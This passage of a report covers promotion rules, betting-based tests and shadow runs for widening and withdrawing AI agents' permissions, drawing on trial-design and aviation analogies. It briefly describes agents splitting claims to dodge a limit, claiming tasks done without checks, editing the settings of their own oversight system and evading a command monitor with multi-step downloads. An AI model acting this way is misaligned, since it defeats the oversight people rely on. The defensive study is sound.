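2. Ignore every case that both get right or both get wrong, because it doesn't show which is better.
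3. Start with an imaginary stake of 1. On each remaining case, bet half the current stake that the new version is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. Accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerable chance of accepting a version that is no better. If α is 5%, the stake has to reach 20.
5. If the cases run out first, keep the old version.

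If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the average stake over many such tests can't rise above 1. If more than one in 20 of these tests reached a stake of 20, those tests alone would push the average above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, whenever the tester stops. This is Ville's inequality.

Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a new version, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. Every loss takes almost two more wins to make up.

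When incidents are rare, most cases don't help the company determine which version is safer. Suppose the old refund agent has a true incident rate of 2%, the new one has 1%, and they fail on unrelated claims. Their outcomes would differ on only about 3% of claims, and the new agent would do better on about two-thirds of those. Reaching a stake of 20 would take roughly 2,500 claims on average.

Betting can also test one agent against a fixed limit. Zhou and colleagues use it to find groups of cases on which an AI system falls below a required standard, with the auditor choosing which cases to try next as the test proceeds. The refund company could use a similar bet to show that a version's incident rate is below 1%. It could multiply the stake by 0.9975/0.99 after every clean case and by 0.25 after every incident. With no incidents, the stake would reach 20 after 397 cases. A single test of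 fixed length would need 299. The bet needs more because it lets the company check the result every day and stop at any time. Each incident would add about 184 clean cases to the requirement.

### How well does PACE work?

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. In the main experiment, the starting instructions included a deliberately harmful sentence, so one edit, removing it, was certain to help a lot. The acceptance rules used the same 40 problems throughout, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted change had really helped. A change counted as false if accuracy on those 120 didn't rise, and as harmful if it fell. The table gives averages over five runs:

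| Model and rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Harmful | Real gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, keep if better | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion parameters, keep if better | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

PACE accepted only the one real improvement. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. The 20-point advantage on the larger model is uncertain because results under the keep-if-better rule varied a lot between runs. An ordinary fixed-length paired test did just as well as PACE in this experiment, so most of the benefit came from requiring strong evidence rather than from stopping early.

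In a second experiment, the agents' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and accuracy on the smallest model fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted about one change in three runs on each of the two smaller models, including false ones, and none on the largest. Three runs per model are too few to establish PACE's error rate.

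A strict test also misses small improvements. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, the keep-if-better rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. Hu and Tang found a larger gap in a few exploratory runs with a related betting test. With 16 questions, the test accepted no changes on a task where the keep-if-better rule gained almost 16 points. With 64 questions, the test gained 16.0 points and the rule gained 17.8.

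PACE's guarantee covers each decision separately. If the refund company tests 20 useless edits with α at 5%, it could still accept one of them on average. The guarantee also assumes the company settled on the edit before seeing its results on the test cases. Hu and Tang note that first using those cases to choose the best of several edits, or reusing the cases round after round, invalidates the guarantee. ZayxShawn reused the same problems and relies on the experiments, not the proof, to show that PACE still works then.

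Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, offer a guarantee that covers a whole run. Their method, BranchCert, compares a batch of edits with the current program and divides one error allowance among all the rounds. For example, a company could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous round's allowance in each later one. The allowances would never total more than 5%, but later rounds would need much stronger evidence.

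BranchCert limits the chance of being wrong about which program would score better if someone ran them all on every task in a fixed set. It can't guarantee that the winner will do better on other tasks, so a company would still need fresh cases to estimate the incident rate in live use.

### An honest estimate or a better choice?

Testing the winner on fresh cases gives an unbiased estimate of its performance and can show that it is worse than it looked, but doesn't help find a better one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) makes this point about splitting data to evaluate a policy that chooses a treatment for each person.

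They suggest planning for the later test when choosing a policy. Their method considers both how much a policy should improve results and how likely the test is to confirm the improvement. The policies most likely to pass stay close to current practice and are expected to bring small but reliable gains. A company could similarly choose a modest edit it can test properly over a more ambitious one whose benefit it couldn't confirm with the cases available.

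Hu and Tang's preregistered runs show that adding a confirmation step can make results worse. They tested a rule that chose an edit on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. It scored 1.6 points lower than simply keeping the best edit, though the difference could be due to chance. On one task with the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 6.4 points worse and scored lower in all eight pairs of runs.

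With only 16 questions, each half had eight, so the choice was noisier and many real improvements failed to win on both halves. The loop also reused the same confirming questions in every round, so they were fresh only in the first round. By the end, the loop's score on its own questions was still 10 to 18 points above its accuracy on held-out questions.

Requiring confirmation reduced the share of accepted changes that were harmful. Of the 31 changes that passed both halves, 5 (16%) were harmful, compared with 19 of the 69 (28%) that the loops accepted when they kept whatever looked best. But the stricter rule also rejected real improvements, which reduced accuracy more than avoiding harmful changes raised it. A company that mainly wants to avoid harm may still prefer the stricter rule.

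### Can the company combine both tests?

After 200 pilot cases and 200 fresh ones, it is tempting to report the result for all 400. But the pilot half is still biased by the selection. Khan, Kimani and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for treatment selection in phase II/III clinical trials*, study trials that test several treatments, continue with the most promising and then analyse all the data together. The bias that remains is:

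bias of the pooled result = bias of the first stage × first stage's share of the information

For the best of 20 refund agents, the pilot understates the true rate by 0.65 points on average. Pooling it with an equally long fresh test leaves half of that bias, about 0.33 points. With 1,000 fresh cases, the pilot is a sixth of the pooled data, so the bias falls to about 0.11 points.

An adjusted estimate can use both stages without this bias. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, describe one for counts, such as the number of patients who respond to a drug. It is calculated by taking the total from both stages and averaging the second-stage rate over every split of that total that would have let the trial continue, with more weight on the likelier splits.

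Suppose the refund company continues with any version that has at most two incidents in 200 pilot cases. One version has one incident in the pilot and two in 200 fresh cases. The pooled rate is 3/400, or 0.75%, and the fresh rate alone is 1%. The pilot could have contained zero, one or two of the three incidents, but not all three, because the version would then have failed. Averaging the fresh rate over the allowed splits, weighted by how likely each split is, gives 0.86%.

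If a version needs a perfect pilot to be selected, any incidents it has must come from the second stage. The adjusted estimate is then the incident rate in the fresh test, and the pilot adds nothing to it. This is roughly the refund company's situation, because the winner among 20 versions will usually have had a perfect pilot.

Removing the bias can also make an estimate less precise. Khan and colleagues simulated trials of four treatments that all had no effect. On average, simple pooling made the chosen treatment appear to reduce the death rate by about 5%. Their unbiased estimate almost eliminated this bias, but its typical error was about 8% larger than that of simple pooling. A shrinkage estimate removed less than half of the bias but had the smallest typical error. When one treatment was clearly the best and the trial chose it, simple pooling had hardly any bias.

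The shrinkage formula from the previous section can use all 400 refund cases. With three incidents in total, it gives (2 + 3) / (100 + 400), or 1%. If the prior is right, this estimate needs no further adjustment for selection, but the company has to rely on the prior, which it could have avoided by using the fresh test alone.

The company should decide how to combine the pilot and fresh-test results before the fresh test starts. It should also fix the number of fresh cases in advance, or use a test designed for early stopping. *Combined assessment of early and late‐phase outcomes in orphan drug development* (Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes, 2021) shows that adding favourable Phase II results to Phase III results afterwards exaggerates a drug's benefit and increases the risk of approving an ineffective one. Analysing Phase III alone or planning the combination from the start avoids this.

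The temptation to count earlier results alongside the fresh test is greatest when data are scarce. Pateras and colleagues give the example of migalastat, a drug for the rare Fabry disease, which European regulators assessed using two trials with 67 and 52 patients. The main result of the first trial was inconclusive, but favourable secondary results, including kidney function, led to the second. Regulators then considered both trials together. The drug may well work, but the results that led to the second trial weren't independent confirmation that it does.

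Pooling also assumes that both tests measured the same agent doing the same work. If the company edited the instructions after the pilot, or the fresh cases include kinds of claims the pilot excluded, even an adjusted estimate would mix two different rates. The company should then rely on the fresh test alone.

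## In what steps should permissions grow, and when should they be withdrawn?

An organisation should widen an agent's permissions in steps small enough that it could bear the harm if the agent were as bad as its record leaves possible. It should withdraw permissions more quickly than it grants them, and some actions should always need a person's approval. Researchers and practitioners have proposed several promotion rules for deciding when to widen an agent's permissions, but none fully deals with all three problems of selection, short records and changed conditions.

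### The promotion rules proposed so far

The simplest rule lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, but ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The rule also doesn't account for how many versions the organisation tried. If all 20 refund agents had a true incident rate of 10%, about seven would pass. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that a clean record, including the longer ones they propose, may be due more to careful reviewers than to a safe agent. They know of no way to correct for this from the record alone.

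A second rule promotes an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. Jarmak traces this figure to one practitioner's article, which reports no measurement to support it. If reviewers changed only the proposals that broke policy, 19 versions in the refund company's 20 pilots would pass, including one with ten incidents in 200 cases. The rule also sets no minimum number of cases. An agent that needs correction 10% of the time has a 39% chance of reaching 95% over 20 proposals, but less than a 1% chance over 200. An agent could also pass because its reviewers had stopped reading the proposals.

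Jarmak would also record what happened after each approval. Reviewers have probably become less careful if they approve proposals unchanged more often while people have to reverse more of the agent's actions. The record should include rejected and abandoned proposals, because leaving them out makes the agent look better.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule based on the trend in an agent's correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. They measure this rate over consecutive windows containing equal numbers of outputs. The agent moves up a level on one skill if its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed limit, and if a person signs off. An organisation with a reliable automatic quality score can also require a passing score.

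An agent that isn't improving can meet the two conditions on correction rates by luck. If each window has 50 refunds, the limit is 2% and the agent's true correction rate stays at 2%, the agent has about a 33% chance of passing any one check and a 70% chance of passing at least one of the first three. But an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't pass, because no rate is lower than zero. Weber and Taneja's small demonstration tested whether their system could recover quality when requests changed, not whether the promotion rule chose safe agents.

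Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. They estimate that in 23% of the episodes where the agent edited code, no independent check, such as a test, followed the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after an edit, 186 had no check in between. Khan and Kumar propose five levels of autonomy, with stricter evidence requirements at higher levels. For example, before agents could build on each other's work without step-by-step approval, at least 95% of their claims to have finished a task would need independent proof, compared with 42% in these sessions. An agent would automatically lose its level if its results got worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

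This approach stops an agent's own report from counting as success, which would matter for a refund agent that marks its own claims as resolved. But Khan and Kumar haven't tested their targets, and their prototype records only that a check ran, so even a failed check counts as proof.

In Shajari's system, an agent keeps a permission only while the evidence supporting it still applies. If someone replaces a trading agent's model, for example, the agent might keep its permission to analyse shares but lose permission to place orders until someone has evaluated the new model. Shajari tested the system in simulated trading. Each organisation using it must decide how much evidence is enough.

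| Promotion rule | Allows for selection among versions? | Allows for few observations? | Allows for changed conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clean approvals | No | No | No |
| 95% approved unchanged | No | No | No |
| Clean runs based on a tolerable failure rate (Taneja and Weber) | No | Yes | No |
| Falling correction rate (Weber and Taneja) | No | Partly, through repeated windows | Partly, through automatic demotion |
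| Evidence gates (Khan and Kumar) | No | No minimum number of tasks | Yes, through new tests and demotion |
| Authority tied to applicable evidence (Shajari) | No | Depends on the organisation's policy | Yes |

All six rules apply to one agent at a time, so none accounts for how many others the organisation tried. The refund company could correct for this by applying its rule only to fresh cases that it collects after choosing a version.

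### How medicine, aviation and software widen exposure

When cancer researchers first give a new drug to people, they usually start far below the highest dose they expect to be safe and raise the dose slowly toward it, according to *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*. They typically aim to find the dose at which a target share of patients have unacceptable side effects. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* puts that share at around 20% to 33%.

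The most common design, called 3+3, treats patients in groups of three. Researchers usually raise the dose if none of the three has a serious side effect and stop if two or more do. If only one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and raise it only if none of the new patients has a serious side effect. With groups this small, a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing, and one that seriously harms half of them has a 17% chance. Statisticians have developed better designs, but *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) found that 49% of 84 first trials of targeted cancer drugs still used 3+3.

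One alternative, escalation with overdose control, limits the risk directly. Before treating each patient, researchers use all the results so far to choose a dose that has a preset probability, such as 25%, of being above the highest tolerable one. Some versions change this probability during the trial. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, warn that some ways of changing it can lead to a higher recommended dose immediately after a patient has a bad reaction. A company that accepts more risk at each stage could similarly end up widening an agent's permissions just after an incident.

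The refund company could use the same principle. After 200 clean cases, its chosen version has a one-in-five chance of a true incident rate above 1%. If 1% is the highest rate the company can accept, it could go ahead under a 25% cut-off but not under a 5% one. Cancer patients may accept a 25% risk because they are seriously ill and have few other options, but a refund company rarely has such a strong reason.

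Aviation regulators rely on much longer records. They normally require twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's flight of an airport at single-engine speed. A set of standards called ETOPS extends this limit in steps. Under US rules, the target rate for in-flight engine shutdowns is at most 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for a 120-minute limit, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for longer limits. An aircraft type that qualifies through experience in service generally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.02, that would include five shutdowns, so regulators can estimate the rate from actual failures instead of relying on a clean record.

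They count engine shutdowns because crashes are far too rare to measure. If engines failed independently at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, an aircraft would lose both engines within three hours of each other about once in 400 million flight-hours. A shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, would make this more likely. The refund company could likewise count a more common warning sign, such as how often its payment system blocks a refund the agent attempts.

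An aircraft can also qualify without a long service record. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with US approval for 180 minutes, based on its design and an extensive test programme.

Software companies often release updates gradually, but their steps can be much larger. Apple lets developers send an app update automatically to 1% of users on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next six days. After the first day, each day's exposure is 1.1 to 2 times the total of all earlier days. This pace suits problems that show up within hours, such as crashes, and the developer can pause the release. A wrong refund might go unnoticed for weeks, so the refund company would need longer stages even if it used the same percentages.

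### An illustrative rule for the size of each step

A company can set the size of a step by deciding how many incidents it is willing to risk. The following rule is an illustration rather than an established standard. After n clean cases, the agent's incident rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. In a further stage of m cases, the expected number of incidents is therefore at most about:

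3m / n

If the company can accept B expected incidents in a stage, the stage can have up to B × n / 3 cases, where n is the number of cases so far. Accepting 3 expected incidents lets the total number of cases double, while accepting 0.3 lets it grow by only a tenth.

| Budget of expected incidents per stage | Length of the next stage after 200 clean cases | Clean stages needed to reach 10,000 cases in total |
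|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 6 |
| 1 | 67 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 42 |

The budget of three incidents in the next 200 cases is a cautious limit. The refund company's chosen version has an expected incident rate of 0.67%, so it should have about 1.3 incidents in those cases.

Most agents will eventually have an incident, and the rule can account for one. After one incident in n cases, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A company with a budget of 3 and one incident in 400 cases should first find out what caused it. The company could then run about 250 more cases, compared with 400 if there had been no incident.

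Incidents also differ in cost. If the company caps unattended refunds at $50, three wrong ones cost at most $150. Raising the cap to $200 could make each mistake four times as expensive, so the next stage should be a quarter as long. The agent may also handle large claims differently, and then its record on small claims would be weak evidence of how it handles large ones.

Each step that adds a permission requires a new record for that permission and gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass by luck. With 95% confidence at each step, the chance of at least one wrong bound over ten steps could be as high as 40%. To keep this at 5% overall, the company could allow a 0.5% chance of error at each step. The bound after n clean cases then becomes 5.3/n, so each step needs almost 1.8 times as many clean cases. Alternatively, the company could allow 2.5% at the first step and halve the allowance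 each time, which gives bounds of 3.7/n, 4.4/n and 5.1/n for the first three steps.

This correction isn't needed if the permission and the work stay the same, the record keeps accumulating, and any incident ends the expansion. An agent must then get through all the earlier cases without an incident to reach the later ones, so additional checks don't give it another chance to pass.

### Trial runs in which nothing takes effect

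The agent has no record under a new permission, so n is zero and the exposure rule allows no live cases. The company can first build a record through shadow runs, in which the agent decides real cases as if it had the wider permission but its decisions have no effect. For the refund agent, the company could replace the payment tool with a copy that records each payment without making it. Staff would handle the same claims as usual, and a reviewer would compare the results.

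Shadow runs can reveal behaviour that the agent has no reason to show in a reviewed pilot. For example, the company could find out, without losing any money, whether the agent splits large claims to stay under its $200 limit.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a similar benefit at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent in shadow mode was screening new customers for links to money laundering. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A simulated test then exposed the fault. Under Vietnamese law, the bank would have been liable for the missed matches.

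Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose a sequence of five stages for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters:

1. Benchmark tasks, including some that the agent should recognise as impossible to answer.
2. Archived emergencies, with the agent's output compared with the maps that analysts delivered at the time.
3. Shadow runs during live emergencies.
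4. Supervised use, with the normal quality checks.
5. Autonomy for low-consequence tasks, which the agent loses if its performance drifts.

The tests include impossible tasks because an agent that is good at answering may be bad at declining. On one benchmark, the model that scored best on solvable tasks correctly rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another model rejected 90%. This matters for a refund agent, which will have to pass difficult claims to a person. Angelidis and colleagues found no published replay or shadow study of an agent in their field and conclude that present evidence supports only assistive roles.

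Shadow runs can't show how customers react to the agent's decisions. If the agent refuses a claim in a shadow run, the customer never sees the refusal and so never argues. The agent gets no practice with long disputes, and customers can't learn its weaknesses, so the first live stage should still be small. Staff decisions can also be wrong, so when the agent and staff disagree, someone has to check the written policy instead of assuming that the agent made the mistake.

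### Which cases belong in the same record?

A company should keep a separate record for each kind of action, because a good record on one may not be evidence of safety on another. In Jarmak's example, an agent's hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that it can safely replace passwords and access keys. A failed restart is usually easy to retry, but a mistake with access keys could lock people out of the systems they need to fix it.

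When each type of action is judged on its own record, it is hard to gather enough evidence to let the agent take rare actions alone. Suppose the refund agent has handled 1,000 claims without an incident, of which 900 were about damaged items, 95 were about late deliveries and five were long disputes. Five disputes without an incident rule out only incident rates above 45% for disputes. The company could let the agent handle damaged items alone while a person continues to approve its decisions on disputes. It could also use shrinkage to borrow some evidence from similar types of claim, but it would have to justify treating them as similar.

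An agent's record should normally start again when its model changes. Shajari describes three ways an organisation can respond to a change in an agent: limit the agent to recommendations or approved actions until there is new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all its permissions if the original evidence explicitly covered that kind of change. The refund company might use the first response for a new model and the third for a new product name in the agent's instructions.

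The company can still use its test cases after a complete reset. It can run the new model on old claims that the previous model never learned from, then on live claims in a shadow run. This could take days, while the original record took months to collect. The result would still depend on whether the old claims resemble current ones.

Some systems let an agent change itself once it has performed well. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents that repair computer networks, and agents at the highest level can refine their own operating procedures. An agent that does this may no longer behave as it did when it was promoted, so each significant revision would need its own evidence.

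### When to withdraw a permission

Withdrawing a permission can require weaker evidence than granting it, since a mistaken withdrawal usually adds only some reviewing time. The network repair system, for example, automatically moves an agent down a level for one category of fault if its failure rate there passes a threshold within a set period. Weber and Taneja's system also demotes an agent automatically if people correct it too often or its cases look too unfamiliar, but a person must approve promoting it again.

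The number of incidents that triggers withdrawal should depend on how many tasks the agent handles. Suppose the refund company can accept an incident rate of 0.5%, and the agent handles 1,000 refunds a week. An agent at that limit would average five incidents a week, so withdrawing the permission after one incident would stop it almost every week. If the trigger is ten incidents in a week, that agent has about a 3% chance of losing the permission in any given week, while an agent whose rate had risen to 2% would almost certainly lose it.

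These figures assume that someone checks every refund. If the company checks only one in ten, it would find an average of two incidents a week from the 2% agent and one every two weeks from the 0.5% agent. With a trigger of three, it would miss the 2% agent in about two weeks out of three. Reducing review after a promotion therefore makes it harder to notice that the promotion was a mistake.

Some events should lead to withdrawal whatever the rate, including a single attempt to get around a limit, a broken incident log or an unevaluated change of model. If unusual claims suddenly increase, such as after a product recall, those claims could go back to a reviewer while the agent continues with the rest.

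Because of regression to the mean, an agent that loses a permission after a bad week will probably do better the next week even if nobody fixes anything. The company should therefore test a repaired agent on new cases before restoring the permission.

Withdrawal also has to apply to actions already under way. If the agent has approved 300 refunds to be paid overnight, taking away its permission at 6 pm won't stop them unless the payment system checks the permission again before paying. Shajari's solution is to number each version of an agent's authority. If an agent places an order under version 41 and its authority changes to version 42 before the order goes through, the system rejects the order.

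The World Economic Forum advises organisations to confirm at deployment that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and return to the previous way of working without delay. They should test all three. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them, but an audit found that some scripts let actions through when a component was missing.

### Actions that no clean record should unlock

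Some actions can do so much damage that a company could never collect enough evidence to let an agent take them alone. Suppose one wrong action would cost $1 million, and the company will accept an expected loss of at most $100 per action. By the 3/n bound, the agent would first need to complete 30,000 actions without an error, which would take 82 years at one a day.

Taneja and Weber sort an agent's actions into 33 classes and permanently require approval for 13 of them, including running destructive commands, using credentials and releasing software to users. These actions can come up often in ordinary work. They had an agent install 53 add-ons whose documentation included an action from these 13 classes. In 23 of the 53 installations, the agent attempted such an action, and their system stopped it each time.

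Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a ceiling on an agent's authority. Good performance can earn the agent more authority below the ceiling, but only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling itself. One reason is that agents often produce the evidence of their own performance, such as test results and error logs. Someone who manipulated an agent could use it to build a good record and gain access to something more valuable.

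Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects stay below the ceiling if an outside monitor that the agent can't control checks every action and judges its effects correctly. These conditions can be hard to meet. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with command-line access could edit the settings that turn their system on. The system also judges one command at a time. In their tests, it caught most disguised versions of dangerous commands but missed all three that would download a program, make it executable and run it in separate steps.

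A company can sometimes make an action safe enough to take off the list by reducing the harm a mistake would cause, which a longer clean record cannot do. If deleted customer records stay recoverable for 30 days, a wrong deletion no longer causes permanent loss. A one-day delay before large refunds leave the company's account would give someone time to stop them.

### The costs of going slowly

Expanding permissions slowly takes a lot of reviewing. Under Taneja and Weber's rule of 59 consecutive clean approvals, an agent that fails 5% of the time would need an average of 392 approvals to qualify. For actions where they would tolerate a failure rate of only 2%, an agent that fails 2% of the time would need an average of 965.

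These figures describe agents that fail exactly as often as the limit allows, and a good rule should hold such agents back. An agent that fails 1% of the time would need only about 81 approvals on average to get 59 clean ones in a row, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would need about 61. Restarting the count after each failure is still wasteful because it discards all the earlier evidence. If an organisation decides in advance to allow one failure, 93 cases with no more than one failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%.

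Reviewers may also stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Taneja and Weber report that the developers of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, have seen users turn on unattended mode once requests arrive faster than they can read them. A very strict approval rule could therefore lead to less oversight than a moderate one.

One remedy is to let the agent take low-risk actions without approval sooner. In Taneja and Weber's test, 145 of 170 interruptions were for ordinary commands. Letting those run unattended would have cut interruptions by 85%, and the user would still have reviewed every action in the most dangerous classes. The World Economic Forum notes that fixed software rules, such as one that blocks any refund larger than the original purchase, can also replace some human checks.

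Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors among the actions that people still review. If the refund company plants 20 policy violations and its reviewers catch 12, they are probably missing about 40% of the agent's real violations too. Two recorded incidents in 200 cases would then suggest a true count of three or four. The company would also know that it should fix its review process before relying on the agent's record.

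Delay has drawbacks even when review works well. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* notes that choosing too low a dose can make a cancer drug look ineffective in later trials. For the refund company, suppose staff working without the agent break policy in 3% of cases and the agent's true rate is 0.67%. Every 1,000 refunds left with staff would then produce about 23 more incidents than if the agent handled them.

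The company doesn't know the agent's true error rate, but it can set the budget for each stage by comparing the agent with its staff, who would make about six mistakes in the next 200 refunds. After 200 clean cases under the same conditions, the upper bound on the agent's mistakes in those refunds is about three, so doubling its exposure is reasonable if its mistakes cost no more than the staff's. If the staff made mistakes in only 0.1% of cases, the company would expect 0.2 mistakes from them in the same 200 refunds. The agent would then need about 3,000 clean cases before the company could say with the same confidence that it was no worse.

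Delay also does less harm in some settings than in others. Angelidis and colleagues argue that when a disaster-mapping agent declines a request, an emergency service loses minutes, whereas a wrong map that looks certain can lead to deaths. Refunds are closer to the opposite case, because most mistakes are small and customers dislike waiting. The refund company can therefore move quickly with small refunds and still require a person's approval for large ones.
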